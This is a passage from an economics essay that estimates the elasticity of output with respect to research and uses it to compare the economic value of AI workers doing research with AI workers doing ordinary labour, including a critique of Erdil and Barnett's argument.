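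Bloom and colleagues later looked at individual products and found that research productivity was falling for almost all of them, which seems to contradict the assumption that β is zero. But Trammell, in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, doesn't think this is conclusive. He cites an argument by Aghion and co-authors that when a product becomes too hard to improve, entrepreneurs can replace it with one that has more room for improvement. Research productivity could then fall for every product that economists track without falling for the economy as a whole.

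Trammell's own objection is that nearly all of these models imply that an economy could grow explosively by making fewer products. As the range of products shrank, each remaining product would get more researchers, so the efficiency of making it would grow faster and faster. The models also assume that large enough quantities of old products can make up for a lack of new ones. Taken literally, they imply that real GDP could become infinite in an arbitrarily short time if the range of products shrank fast enough.

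Real economies can't move researchers between products instantly, but Trammell argues that cutting the range of products would still be extremely worthwhile if the models were right. Any country, or even a single firm, could have done this, and it is hard to believe that everyone has missed such an opportunity.

Red tape and changes in culture may also have made researchers less productive, a suggestion Trammell credits to Patrick Collison, who helped found the "progress studies" movement. If this explains part of the decline in research productivity, the true β is smaller than it appears from the aggregate record, and more research would raise output more in the long run. Trammell's best guess is that harder ideas account for most of the decline but not all.

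### Limits on how many researchers can work at once

Young's 1998 model avoids the problem with shrinking product ranges because extra researchers on the same product soon add very little, so a larger research workforce is useful only if it has more products to work on. Trammell finds it plausible that an extreme version of this holds, in which the efficiency of making a given product can't grow faster than some maximum rate. For example, perhaps no team, however large or brilliant, could double an assembly line's efficiency in five minutes.

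Trammell and Korinek apply the same idea to technology as a whole. Growth rises with the number of researchers but never exceeds a ceiling, perhaps because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Suppose, for example, that annual growth is 1.5% × R/(R + 0.5), where R is research input relative to today. At today's research input, growth is 1% a year. Doubling research raises it to 1.2%, a tenfold increase raises it to 1.43%, and a hundredfold increase raises it to only 1.49%.

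The Jones equation has no such ceiling. Even with λ = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in research would immediately raise growth from 1% to 10%. In the Jones model, growth stayed steady in the past because more research made up for ideas becoming harder to find. If instead growth stayed steady because it was already close to a ceiling, doubling research again would hardly raise it.

The maximum growth rate may rise as technology improves. Trammell and Korinek suggest that automated research systems may be easier to run in parallel than teams of people, and that better hardware could reduce the remaining losses over time. They say we can only speculate about how quickly the maximum would rise.

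Weak incentives could limit research even where extra researchers would be productive. In many growth models, a firm profits from an invention only until a competitor improves on it. If improvements came faster and faster, each inventor's period of profit would shrink towards zero and firms would stop paying for research. Even if λ/β were high, a large fall in the cost of research could then have little effect on growth unless governments or other funders paid for the research instead.

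## Estimates of the research elasticity

The examples above use a research elasticity of 0.35. Most other estimates fall between about 0.2 and 0.6. Much of the disagreement is about how much of past productivity growth came from research. Some economists credit research with all of it, and infer the elasticity from how fast research effort had to grow to keep productivity rising. Others try to measure what R&D spending contributed, and find that it accounts for about half of the growth.

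### Crediting research with all productivity growth

The 0.35 comes from work by Bloom and colleagues. For the whole US economy, they divided TFP growth by the effective number of researchers in each decade from the 1930s. Research effort rose 23-fold while TFP growth ended somewhat lower, so growth per researcher fell by a factor of about 41, or 5.1% a year.

To get β from this, set λ to 1 in the idea production function and divide both sides by R:

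g_A / R = θ · A^(−β)

The left side is growth per researcher, which falls by β percent whenever A rises by one percent. Over the period, growth per researcher fell 5.1% a year while TFP rose about 1.65% a year, so β is 5.1/1.65, or about 3.1. Permanently adding one percent more researchers would then raise TFP by 1/3.1, or about 0.32%.

This 0.32 is the response of TFP to the number of researchers, with capital fixed. Converting it to the long-run response of output to research spending, as described earlier, happens to give almost the same number, 0.35. For other values of β the two can be far apart, so it is safer to convert every estimate. With λ = 1, the formula is

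research elasticity = 1 / (0.6·β + 1)

where β is the value for TFP and the number of researchers.

Setting λ to 1 was an assumption, because a record of fairly steady growth can be used to estimate λ/β but not λ and β separately. The assumption affects λ/β much less than it affects β. Research effort grew about 4.3% a year, and the growth rate of TFP shrank by about 0.8% a year. The drag from harder ideas, β × 1.65, therefore exceeded the boost from extra research, λ × 4.3, by 0.8, so β = (4.3·λ + 0.8)/1.65. If λ is 0.5 instead of 1, β falls from 3.1 to 1.8, but λ/β falls only from 0.32 to 0.28.

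To estimate λ on its own, economists would need research to jump suddenly, before technology had time to change. They could then estimate λ from the immediate rise in growth and β from how quickly that rise faded. In practice, years pass between doing research and using the results, which makes the two hard to separate.

Bloom and colleagues made the same calculation for particular products and industries, where they could measure progress more directly, for example by crop yields or the number of transistors on a chip. The results vary a great deal:

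| | Yearly fall in growth per researcher | β |
|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 6.8% | 0.2 |
| US agriculture | 3.7% | 2.2 |
| Whole US economy | 5.1% | 3.1 |
| Corn yields | 6.2–9.9% | 4.5–7.2 |

The range for corn depends on how broadly one defines corn research. Chips have the lowest β in the table, even though doubling chip density on schedule now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Density grew about 35% a year, so the fall in growth per researcher was small relative to the progress made. Corn yields grew only about 1.4% a year, but growth per researcher fell about as fast as it did for chips, or faster.

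Research can move away from products that have become hard to improve, so the economy-wide β is the better guide to the effect of more research in general, even though it measures progress less directly.

### The falling average ability of researchers

Some of the decline in growth per researcher may come from changes in who does research. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that the share of American workers in research rose from 0.6% in 1960 to 1.4% in 2017. If the people best suited to research were mostly doing it already, the newcomers would have lowered researchers' average ability.

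Dividing research spending by graduates' average pay, as Bloom and his co-authors do, doesn't remove this effect. If graduates' average ability falls, their average pay also falls relative to what a graduate of constant ability would earn, so the calculation counts each less able researcher as a full one.

Nobody has measured researchers' ability directly over this period, so Ekerdt and Wu inferred it from earnings. They identified researchers with a survey that asks American graduates what they mainly do at work, and extended the series back to 1960 with census data. In the survey, researchers who left for other work earned about 8% less than those who stayed, while graduates who moved into research earned roughly 20% more than those who stayed in other work. Both patterns suggest that people who are good at research also tend to be good at other graduate jobs, and that the researchers closest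 to leaving are weaker than average.

The other main evidence is that graduates' earnings became more unequal as the share of workers with degrees rose from about 10% to 37%. The model explains this by supposing that colleges admitted people from further down the range of ability. It implies that researchers' average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. Almost all of the decline comes from the expansion of college. Research took a shrinking share of graduates, which raised the average slightly.

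A fall of 49% over 57 years is about 1.2% a year. (The paper gives 0.86%, which is the total divided by the number of years, without compounding.) The number of researchers grew 2.6% a year by their estimate, so research effort adjusted for ability grew only about 1.4% a year. With TFP growth of 1.5% a year, this correction lowers β from 1.72 to 0.93 and, by the formula above, raises the research elasticity from 0.49 to 0.64.

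The exact figure depends on how fast the number of researchers grew. Ekerdt and Wu also describe the rise as sixfold, which implies growth closer to 3.1% a year than 2.6% and would lower the corrected elasticity to 0.56. "About 0.6" is therefore a fair summary of their result.

The ability correction explains only part of the gap between 0.35 and 0.6. If we subtract 1.2 points a year from the growth of research effort in the longer series, β falls from 3.1 to about 2.4 and the elasticity rises from 0.35 to 0.41. Bloom and colleagues tried a similar adjustment of one point a year as a check and got a β of 2.5, or an elasticity of 0.40. The rest of the gap arises because research effort grew faster in the series that starts in the 1930s, and because Ekerdt and Wu treat TFP growth as steady instead of counting its slowdown as a further fall in research productivity.

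In an update with the same title, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) extend the period to 2021 and estimate that ability fell by 52.6%. Adjusting earnings for gender and race barely changes this estimate, but immigration makes a bigger difference. In their model, ability falls by 37.6% since 1970, but by only 31.7% if immigrants' higher rate of entry into research reflects greater ability, an assumption Ekerdt and Wu consider implausible.

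A more serious weakness is that the model attributes the whole rise in earnings inequality among graduates to ability. Pay could have become more unequal for other reasons, such as larger rewards for the most successful people in a field. If a tenth of the rise had another cause, the estimated decline in ability would shrink by roughly 15%, according to the paper's sensitivity analysis.

Some evidence of a decline in researchers' average ability comes from outside the earnings data. Ekerdt and Wu compared scores on a US military aptitude test for two generations of young Americans. Among those who became scientists or engineers, scores were lower and more spread out in the later generation, but scores among other workers showed no such change. They also found that inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s,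 after adjusting for the year of the patent. Experience could explain part of this gap, since the patent data can't fully separate it from generation. A Danish study they cite found that the average IQ of new PhD students dropped substantially after Denmark expanded its PhD places. I think these results make some decline in ability likely, but we can't tell from them whether it was 20% or 50%.

Average researcher ability fell because a larger share of the human workforce went into research, and it would stop falling if that share stopped rising. Copies of an AI researcher are all equally able, so adding more would not lower the average. This is a reason to prefer the corrected elasticity for AI research. However, duplication, which λ measures, depends on the number of researchers, not their share of the workforce, and identical copies might well duplicate each other's work more than people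 do.

### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

The answer depends partly on the benchmark. Bloom and his co-authors ask whether a fixed number of researchers can sustain a constant percentage growth rate. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on their paper, questions why that should be the standard. An alternative is to ask whether each researcher adds a constant absolute amount to technology, which corresponds to β = 1 in the idea production function with λ = 1.

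By this standard, a β of 3.1 still means that ideas have become harder to find, but Ekerdt and Wu's corrected β of 0.93 means that they haven't. A researcher of given ability adds about as much to TFP today as in 1960, but that addition is a smaller percentage of TFP because the level is much higher. The choice of benchmark doesn't change the elasticity.

TFP is also an indirect measure of ideas. If firms took longer to adopt discoveries, or a few large firms kept the best ones to themselves, TFP growth per researcher would fall even if researchers made as many discoveries as before. This doesn't affect predictions of how output responds to research as long as adoption stays slow, but if AI helped firms adopt new ideas faster, an elasticity estimated from past data would be too low.

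Equipment creates an error in the other direction. Part of a research budget buys instruments and computers, and computing has become much cheaper. Dividing the whole budget by wages ignores this fall in prices, so research input may have grown faster than the figures show, in which case the true elasticity is lower than estimated.

Estimates from other studies vary even more widely. Among those that Ekerdt and Wu collected, φ ranges from −19 to 0.88, so β ranges from 20 to 0.12. The lowest β comes from Peters's model of German refugees and rests on the disputed refugee evidence discussed earlier. With that β, 1% more researchers would raise technology by about 8% in the long run, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that research effort rose 23-fold and growth did not accelerate.

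### Measuring what R&D spending contributes

All of these estimates assume that research produced all TFP growth. Epoch AI calls that assumption "unsupported" and starts instead from the contribution of R&D. It cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate that R&D funded by private firms added about 0.2 percentage points a year to US TFP growth between 1988 and 2022, out of a total of about 0.8.

A contribution to growth becomes an elasticity by division. For small changes,

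contribution of R&D = elasticity × growth of the R&D stock

The R&D stock is the sum of past spending, less an allowance for outdated knowledge. If the private stock grew 3.5% a year (an illustrative figure), the elasticity of TFP with respect to it would be 0.2/3.5, or about 0.06. When spending grows at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at that same rate, however quickly old knowledge loses its value.

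The contribution itself is harder to pin down. A firm's R&D also helps its competitors, suppliers and customers, and no market price shows what that help is worth. Anyone doing the accounts therefore has to bring in a rate of return from elsewhere. If one more dollar of R&D stock adds ρ dollars to yearly output, then

elasticity = ρ × (R&D stock / output)

If the research stock equals 15% of output, an elasticity of 0.06 implies a return of 40% a year. Doubling the assumed return would double both the elasticity and the contribution to growth.

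The 0.2 points also seem to leave out the normal return a firm earns on its own R&D, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts under capital. If R&D capital earned 4% of business income and grew 3.5% a year, that return would add 0.14 points.

### Government research

Private accounts don't cover government R&D, and its effect is hard to isolate because governments may spend more on research when the economy is doing well or when scientists expect a breakthrough. Productivity might then rise after a budget increase even if the increase didn't cause it.

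Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens (2023) dealt with this by searching the history of research funding at five large US federal agencies since the Second World War. They looked for changes in appropriations, the sums that Congress allots to each agency, that were made for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy, such as the space race. They then tracked productivity in the years after each change. If the timing of these changes was unrelated to anything else affecting productivity, any later rise in productivity is the effect of the research.

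Productivity rose after increases in non-defence research, but only in the long run. Defence research had no clear effect. Epoch AI reports the researchers' conclusion that government R&D accounts for about a quarter of US TFP growth. That is a large share for its budget, since private R&D spends three times as much and is also credited with about a quarter.

Together the two add about 0.4 percentage points a year, or half of TFP growth. If the combined stock grew 3.5% a year, the elasticity is 0.11 with capital fixed. Dividing by 0.6 to let capital adjust gives 0.19. This adjusted elasticity would be 0.22 if the stock grew 3% a year and 0.13 if it grew 5%. Erdil and Barnett's case for broad automation relies on numbers like these.

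Adding the two contributions gives only a rough total because the estimates cover different periods. The estimate for government research covers the whole period since the war, including the 1950s and 1960s, when federal research budgets grew very fast, while the private estimate starts in 1988. Government R&D may have contributed less than a quarter in the later period because it was growing more slowly.

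### Evidence from firms and from social returns

In a larger body of work, economists compare firms to estimate how output depends on workers, machines and accumulated R&D. Bronwyn Hall, Jacques Mairesse and Pierre Mohnen (2010) surveyed several decades of these studies and found elasticities of output with respect to accumulated R&D from 0.01 to 0.25, centred on about 0.08.

Firm-level estimates measure the effect of a firm's R&D on its own output, which can be larger or smaller than the effect on the economy. They leave out what other firms learn from the research, but they include sales taken from rivals, which add nothing to total output. Causation may also run from output to R&D, because successful firms can afford more research. Comparing a firm with itself in other years reduces this problem but makes errors in measuring R&D more serious, and it usually produces smaller estimates.

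Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers (2020) avoid tracking individual spillovers by looking at the whole economy. They ask what would happen if a country stopped all R&D for a year. In their simplest version, output per person misses a year's growth and stays that much lower forever. With growth of 1.8% and a discount rate of 5% a year, the lost output is worth 0.018/0.05, or 36% of one year's GDP. The R&D would have cost about 2.7% of GDP, so each dollar of R&D brings benefits of about 13 dollars.

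Their more cautious versions allow for delays and for the investment needed to put ideas to use, which lowers the return to around 5 dollars. Published estimates generally range from about 2 to 20 dollars, according to *The returns to R&D*, a review project of the National Bureau of Economic Research.

These high returns per dollar are compatible with a modest elasticity of 0.35 because R&D is a small part of the economy. The calculation assumes that research produced all growth, as Bloom and his co-authors do, and that the loss from a missed year of research is permanent. In the Jones model, researchers would later find some of the missed ideas, and the loss would fade at about the rate at which effective research grows. At 3.5% a year, the 13 dollars become about 8.

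The 13 dollars is also an average return. When researchers duplicate each other's work, an additional dollar returns only λ times the average. If λ is 0.5, the 8 dollars become 4, which would still be an excellent return but much less than 13.

### How much of TFP growth comes from research

The economy-wide methods nearly agree once they credit research with the same share of TFP growth. If R&D had produced all 0.8 points of recent TFP growth, dividing by 3.5 and then by 0.6 would give an elasticity of 0.38, close to the 0.35 from the longer record. If we credit research with half of TFP growth in the longer record, β doubles to 6.2 and the elasticity falls to 0.21, close to the 0.19 from R&D contributions. The growth rate chosen for the stock makes the match look closer than it is, but most of the disagreement is about how much of productivity growth comes from sources other than research.

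Learning by doing is one possible source of TFP growth besides research. Workers and managers get better at making something as they make more of it. An aircraft factory, for example, needs fewer hours of work for its hundredth plane than for its tenth. If this learning drives much of TFP growth, extra production workers raise productivity as well as output, because they add to the economy's experience. Some of the growth credited to research would then be credited to production instead.

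Aggregate figures can't separate the contributions of research and learning by doing, because total past research and total past production have both grown steadily and either could explain the rise in TFP. But the gains from learning tend to run out. After a factory has built enough planes of one design, further practice saves very little until it switches to a new design. To the extent that research supplies the new designs, stopping research would eventually stop much of the learning too, so the long-run elasticity of research should include some of the gains from learning by doing, even though a growth account lists them separately.

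Whether better management counts as research depends on the definition. A retailer that finds a better way to run its warehouses has had an idea that other retailers can copy, as in Romer's model, but official statistics mostly don't record this as R&D. Ekerdt and Wu point out that firms outside manufacturing report only 30% of American R&D, and that some companies with long records of rapid growth, including Walmart, report none.

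This unrecorded research affects the first group of estimates only if it grew faster or slower than recorded research. For estimates based on R&D spending, it accounts for some of the growth that formal R&D doesn't explain. Whether to count it depends on what AI systems would research. If they would work on warehouse layouts as well as new drugs, an estimate based on formal R&D is too low.

Diffusion, the spread of existing ideas to firms that don't yet use them, can also raise TFP for a long time without new research, as can moving workers and capital to where they are more productive. Charles Jones estimates that better allocation explains 0.3 of 1.3 points of US productivity growth. Removing only that share lowers the elasticity from 0.35 to 0.29. Neither process can go on forever, because firms eventually catch up with the best available methods, but both could have inflated the estimate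 for the past 80 years.

The estimates may also be too low, because official statistics probably miss some improvements in the quality of goods, which makes TFP growth look slower than it was. If the true rate was half a percentage point a year higher than the 1.65% above, and research was responsible for the difference, the elasticity would be 0.41 instead of 0.35. Research also helps people live longer and healthier lives, which GDP hardly captures. This is a good reason to value research more highly, but these benefits don't belong in an elasticity of output.

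International spillovers affect the two approaches differently. Studies of how one country's R&D affected its own productivity leave out the benefit to other countries, so they understate the effect of research on world output. American productivity also draws on ideas from abroad, so the error in the estimates based on research effort depends on whether foreign research grew faster than American research.

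Ekerdt and Wu found that the number of researchers in 18 rich countries doubled between 1980 and 2010, growing 2.3% a year, while TFP grew about 1% a year until 2000 and more slowly in the mid-2000s. Assuming 1% TFP growth for the whole period gives an elasticity of 0.42, and allowing for the slowdown would lower it. This is close to the American figures, which suggests that looking at one country hasn't distorted them badly. However, the sample excludes China, whose research workforce has grown much faster.

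I would treat 0.2 as a cautious estimate and 0.6 as an optimistic one. The lower figure leaves out the benefits that formal R&D has abroad, the learning that new products make possible, and the part of R&D's return that counts as capital. The higher figure attributes all TFP growth to research and the whole rise in graduates' earnings inequality to ability. A value of 0.35 is reasonable, but I would not be surprised if it were off by a factor of almost two in either direction.

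In the table, the research elasticity is the long-run response of output to research spending after capital has adjusted. The conversions use a labour exponent of 0.6 and, for the R&D contributions, stock growth of 3.5% a year.

| Source | Quantity measured | Value | Research elasticity | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | β for TFP and number of researchers, US since the 1930s | 3.1 | 0.35 | Research produced all TFP growth |
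| Ekerdt and Wu | The same, adjusted for ability, US 1960–2017 | 0.93 | 0.56–0.64 | As above, and ability explains the rise in graduates' earnings inequality |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, cited by Epoch AI | Private R&D's contribution to US TFP growth, 1988–2022 | 0.2 points a year | 0.10 | The rate of return used for R&D is right |
| Fieldhouse and Mertens, cited by Epoch AI | Government R&D's share of US TFP growth | About a quarter | 0.10 | The chosen budget changes were unrelated to other causes of growth |
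| Private and government R&D combined | Contribution to US TFP growth | 0.4 points a year | 0.19 | The two estimates apply to the same period |
| Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen | Response of a firm's output to its own R&D stock | About 0.08 | Not comparable | R&D causes the differences between firms |
| Benjamin Jones and Summers | Social benefit per dollar of R&D | About $13, or $5 in cautious versions | Not comparable | Without R&D, growth would stop |

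## Comparing the two elasticities: by percent, by worker and by dollar

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett used the lower of these estimates in their 2025 essay for Epoch AI, which argues that most of AI's economic value will come from ordinary work. They were responding to the heads of three AI companies, Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) and Sam Altman (OpenAI), who had all described scientific research as one of the main ways AI would benefit people.

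Erdil and Barnett agree that automated research would be valuable. They expect that an AI that could do all research, and was used for nothing else, would add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth. But they dispute that research would be its most valuable use. Barnett has put the thesis in terms of elasticities, saying that automating research alone would raise output by much less than automating labour outside research. He isn't dismissing technological progress, which he thinks also depends on infrastructure, tools and workers outside the laboratory.

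### The argument step by step

1. Formal R&D explains little of past growth. Private and public R&D each added about 0.2 percentage points a year to US productivity, while output per hour grew about 1.9% a year. R&D therefore accounts for roughly 20% of that growth, and capital deepening for about half.
2. Investment follows the same pattern. The United States spends about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on private R&D, and capital deepening contributed about five times as much to growth as private R&D did.
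3. The labour elasticity is about 0.6, which Erdil and Barnett think is probably about five times the research elasticity. That puts the research elasticity at 0.12.
4. Even if research produced all TFP growth, as Bloom and colleagues assume, the research elasticity would be only about 0.3, or half of labour's.
5. The economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so there is far more ordinary work to automate.

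Erdil and Barnett conclude that broad automation would add more value. The larger economy could also invest more and gain more experience in production, which would raise productivity without formal research.

The first step depends on how we attribute growth from added capital. Jones's method attributes it to technology when better technology is what made the new machines worth buying. By that method, 0.4 points of TFP growth led to about 0.67 points of growth in output per hour (0.4 divided by 0.6). R&D's share is then about a third instead of a fifth.

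The second step is weaker. The private R&D figure covers only benefits that spill over to other firms, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector*. A company deciding how much to spend on research cares about its own return, which the Bureau puts at 0.1 points a year between 1987 and 2024. It is therefore probably a coincidence that both ratios in Erdil and Barnett's comparison are about five. Adding the firms' own return also raises the total contribution of R&D from 0.4 to 0.5 points.

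### Equal percentages over equal periods

The two elasticities in the third step are comparable. The 0.12 for research is close to the figure of 0.11 from R&D contributions, which holds capital fixed, as does the 0.6 for workers. In the long run the elasticities are 0.2 and 1, so the one for workers is still five times as large.

The fourth step mixes time horizons. Its research elasticity of 0.3 is close to the long-run spending elasticity of 0.35, which should be compared with the long-run labour elasticity of 1, not 0.6. Labour's elasticity is therefore about three times as large as research's, not twice.

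| | Capital fixed | Capital adjusted | Labour elasticity ÷ research elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production labour | 0.6 | 1 | |
| Research, using Erdil and Barnett's ratio | 0.12 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Research, from Bloom and colleagues | 0.21 | 0.35 | About 3 |

Half is correct if we count researchers instead of spending. With capital fixed, Bloom and colleagues' figures then give a research elasticity of 0.32, about half the matching labour elasticity of 0.6.

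The gain from more research also takes decades to arrive in full. In the earlier example with λ = 1, one percent more research raises technology by only 0.09% after ten years if the long-run elasticity is 0.35, or by 0.05% if it is 0.2. One percent more labour raises output by 0.6% almost at once.

Erdil and Barnett are right when the comparison is percent for percent. Labour has the larger elasticity on both sets of estimates, and the gap is largest in the short run.

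### Ten million AI workers

One percent more research takes far fewer people than one percent more labour. *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (UN Statistics Division) gives 1,486 full-time-equivalent researchers per million people in 2023, or about 12 million worldwide. *The world labor force has grown by 37 million workers this year* (Gresser 2023) puts the world's labour force that year at 3.6 billion. One percent is therefore about 120,000 researchers, compared with 36 million workers.

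Suppose ten million AI workers become available, each able to do one person's job. If they all do ordinary work, the world's labour grows by 0.28%, and output rises by about 0.17% at first and by 0.28% once capital has adjusted.

If the AI workers all do research, the number of researchers grows by 83%. Output eventually rises by 13% with a research elasticity of 0.2 and by 24% with 0.35. Two million more AI workers would double research input and raise these gains to 15% and 27%. Even with Erdil and Barnett's elasticity of 0.12, which leaves out any extra capital, doubling research input raises output by about 9%.

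The full gain from research takes a long time to arrive, but the gain soon exceeds 0.28%. If λ is 1 and the elasticity is 0.35, technology grows 1.83% a year instead of 1%, and is 0.8% ahead of its old path after one year. If λ is 0.5 and the elasticity is 0.2, technology moves ahead of its old path by only about 0.2% a year at first, so the gain takes about a year and a half to reach 0.28%, plus however long people take to put the results to use.

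These figures treat 83% more researchers as 83% more research, but researchers also need laboratories and instruments. If people and equipment each make up half of research input (in the Cobb–Douglas sense) and nobody buys more equipment, research input rises by only 35%, and the long-run gain at an elasticity of 0.35 falls from 24% to 11%. However, 0.35 is the elasticity with respect to research spending. The same estimates give an elasticity of 0.54 with respect to the number of researchers, which would mean a gain of 39% if equipment kept pace. All of these gains are far above 0.28%.

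### As many AI workers as people

With 3.6 billion AI workers, the comparison is much closer. They double the labour force if they do ordinary work, or raise the number of researchers about 300-fold if they do research.

The table shows both cases. It assumes that firms add capital as soon as it is worthwhile, so the labour elasticity is 1 throughout, and that research input would otherwise have grown 2.86% a year.

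| Use of the AI workers | Ten million: gain after 10 years | Ten million: eventual gain | 3.6 billion: output multiplied by, after 10 years | 3.6 billion: output multiplied by, eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 0.3% | 0.3% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Research, elasticity 0.35, λ = 1 | 6.8% | 24% | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| Research, elasticity 0.35, λ = 0.5 | 3.3% | 24% | 2.2 | 7.4 |
| Research, elasticity 0.2, λ = 1 | 3.8% | 13% | 2.4 | 3.1 |
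| Research, elasticity 0.2, λ = 0.5 | 1.9% | 13% | 1.6 | 3.1 |

With ten million AI workers and an elasticity of 0.35, the eventual gain from research is about 85 times the gain from ordinary work. With 3.6 billion workers, the ratio falls to about six, or to about two if the elasticity is 0.2. At the lower elasticity and with heavy duplication, the gain from ordinary work is still larger after ten years.

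The ranking also depends on which elasticities we pair. With an elasticity of 0.12 for research and 1 for labour, both uses would roughly double output. But only the research figure is for fixed capital. The labour elasticity with capital also held fixed is 0.6, which would multiply output by only 1.5.

The bigger problem is that nobody has seen research suddenly grow 300-fold. US research effort rose 23-fold over most of a century. An 83% increase is well within that range, although a sudden one would still be unusual. The table's figure of 4.5 requires technology growth to jump from 1% a year to about 300%, which is a reason to distrust the formula at this scale.

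Suppose instead that technology can never grow faster than 1.5% a year, as in the earlier example. Then 3.6 billion AI researchers would put technology only about 5% ahead of its old path after ten years, and would need about 140 years to bring it to twice the level of that path. For several generations, the AIs would be better used for ordinary work. Doubling the labour force is also closer to what economies have already experienced than such a large increase in researchers. The labour force grew by about 30% between 2000 and 2023, and economists understand well how capital catches up.

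### What another dollar buys

Comparing by worker favours research more than comparing by dollar does, because researchers earn more than most people. The world spends 1.92% of its GDP on R&D, according to the UN Statistics Division. If half of that goes to researchers' pay and workers as a whole earn 60% of GDP, the average researcher earns about five times as much as the average worker.

AIs able to do research could presumably do other well-paid work too. Ten million of them might then be worth nearly 50 million average workers and, in ordinary jobs, would add 1.3% to output instead of 0.28%. Comparing research with ordinary work dollar for dollar accounts for such differences in pay.

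Erdil and Barnett don't calculate a return per dollar, but their figures are enough to calculate one. If 1% of the research wage bill is $1 billion, then 1% of the wage bill for labour in general is $20 billion, by their 20-to-1 ratio.

If pay matches what workers add, hiring 1% more of them costs $20 billion and adds about $20 billion to output while capital is fixed. Increasing research by 1% costs $1 billion. This eventually adds $4 billion to output if the research elasticity is a fifth of labour's, or $10 billion if it is half.

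More generally,

return on a research dollar ÷ return on a labour dollar = (research elasticity ÷ labour elasticity) × (spending on labour ÷ spending on research)

With a spending ratio of 20, this gives 4 for Erdil and Barnett's own estimate, 7 for the matched pair of 0.35 and 1, and 10 for their reading of Bloom and colleagues. In the long run, an extra dollar of research therefore adds roughly 4 to 10 times as much output as an extra dollar of ordinary labour, even though the research elasticity is smaller.

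The ratio of 20 is based on researchers' pay, whereas the elasticities refer to all R&D, including equipment. Using total R&D instead makes little difference, since Benjamin Jones and Summers put it at about 2.7% of US GDP, and 60% divided by 2.7% is 22. For the world, the ratio is about 31, which would favour research more.

Waiting for the gain reduces its value. For a small increase in research, the share of the long-run gain that has arrived after t years is 1 − e^(−λnt), where n is the growth rate of research input. If we discount future output at a rate r, on top of economic growth, the gain is worth

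λn / (r + λn)

of what it would be worth if it all came at once. With n = 2.86%, r = 5% and λ = 1, that is 36%, so the range of 4 to 10 falls to between 1.5 and 3.6. With λ = 0.5, the fraction is 22% and the range is 0.9 to 2.2. In the worst of these cases, a research dollar is slightly less valuable than a dollar spent on ordinary labour. In the others it is more valuable, though often by much less than the long-run figures suggest.

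Other evidence also points to high returns. Benjamin Jones and Summers's cautious figure of about $5 per dollar is equivalent to a return of 27% a year, according to *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

*The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025) reports that each dollar of accumulated government R&D outside defence adds $1.40 to $2.10 to output a year. The paper assumes that R&D loses 16% of its value annually. If future benefits are also discounted at 5% a year, a dollar of this research is worth about $7 to $10 in total, ignoring the delay before the benefits start. For private research, the paper cites an estimate of 55 cents a year, which comes to about $2.60 on the same assumptions.

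Even the low elasticity in Erdil and Barnett's argument is compatible with a good return per dollar. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Research and Development Contributions and Stocks in the Total Economy* (2018) assumes a return of 30% a year for private R&D and 10% for public R&D. An elasticity calculated from such returns can be small simply because the R&D stock is small compared with output, so a small elasticity doesn't show that another dollar of research achieves little.

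Research would lose its advantage over labour if spending on it rose enough. If the elasticities stay constant, doubling research spending halves the return on the last dollar. If that return starts at four times the return on labour, the two become equal once research spending has roughly quadrupled. *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (Jones and Williams, 1998) similarly estimates that the best level of R&D is at least two to four times the actual level. At the present scale of research, an increase of this size would justify adding millions of AI researchers but not billions, unless they become so cheap that even a low return covers their cost.

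### Why firms might still choose ordinary work

Erdil and Barnett consider two possible explanations for why firms spend so little on research if it pays so well. Most of the benefit may go to people other than the firm that pays, and researchers may duplicate each other's work so much that extra spending achieves little. They find neither implausible, but doubt that R&D could explain most TFP growth, because productivity differs between places and periods for many other reasons. This doubt matters less for the return per dollar, because the long-run figure of four already uses their low estimate of R&D's contribution.

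Low spending is evidence about private returns, because a firm expands its research until another dollar spent there earns it no more than a dollar spent elsewhere. If the last research dollar earns the firm $1, the firm captures a quarter of the benefit when that dollar adds $4 to output and a tenth when it adds $10.

Fieldhouse and Mertens cite a study by Myers and Lanahan, which found that small firms that received research grants from the US Department of Energy captured only 25% to 50% of the value of their research, as measured by patents. If the same were true of an average firm's last research dollar, that dollar would add $2 to $4 to output. This is below most of the 4-to-10 range but close to the discounted figures. Patents are a rough measure of value, and small energy firms may not be typical.

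A firm's private return can also exceed the benefit to society. Two drug companies racing to patent the same molecule both hope to win, but the public gains only one drug. If much AI research were a race like this, firms could spend too much on it. The estimates of λ/β in the Jones model already include past duplication, because they come from the whole economy's productivity record, but they are a less reliable guide to what a million copies of one AI researcher would achieve.

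When deciding where to use an AI worker, a firm will compare what it can earn from each use and ignore the benefit to everyone else. If firms divide AI labour between ordinary work and research as they now divide spending on human labour, they will buy about $20 of ordinary AI work for every dollar of AI research. Both inputs then grow by the same percentage, so the elasticities can be compared directly. A 10% increase in each would eventually raise output by 10% through ordinary work and by about 2% to 3.4% through research.

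Erdil and Barnett's forecast that most of the value will come from broad automation of ordinary work holds up best in this case, even though moving some AI workers into research would raise output further. The forecast can therefore be right even if research is the better use of the next AI worker. Erdil and Barnett also argue that ordinary work is the better use, but their elasticities support the forecast much more strongly than they support this claim.

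The forecast is also fairly sensitive to the division of AI labour. Let s be the share of spending on AI labour that goes to research, and take a small increase in total labour. In the long run, research and ordinary work add equally to output when

research elasticity × s = labour elasticity × (1 − s) / 20

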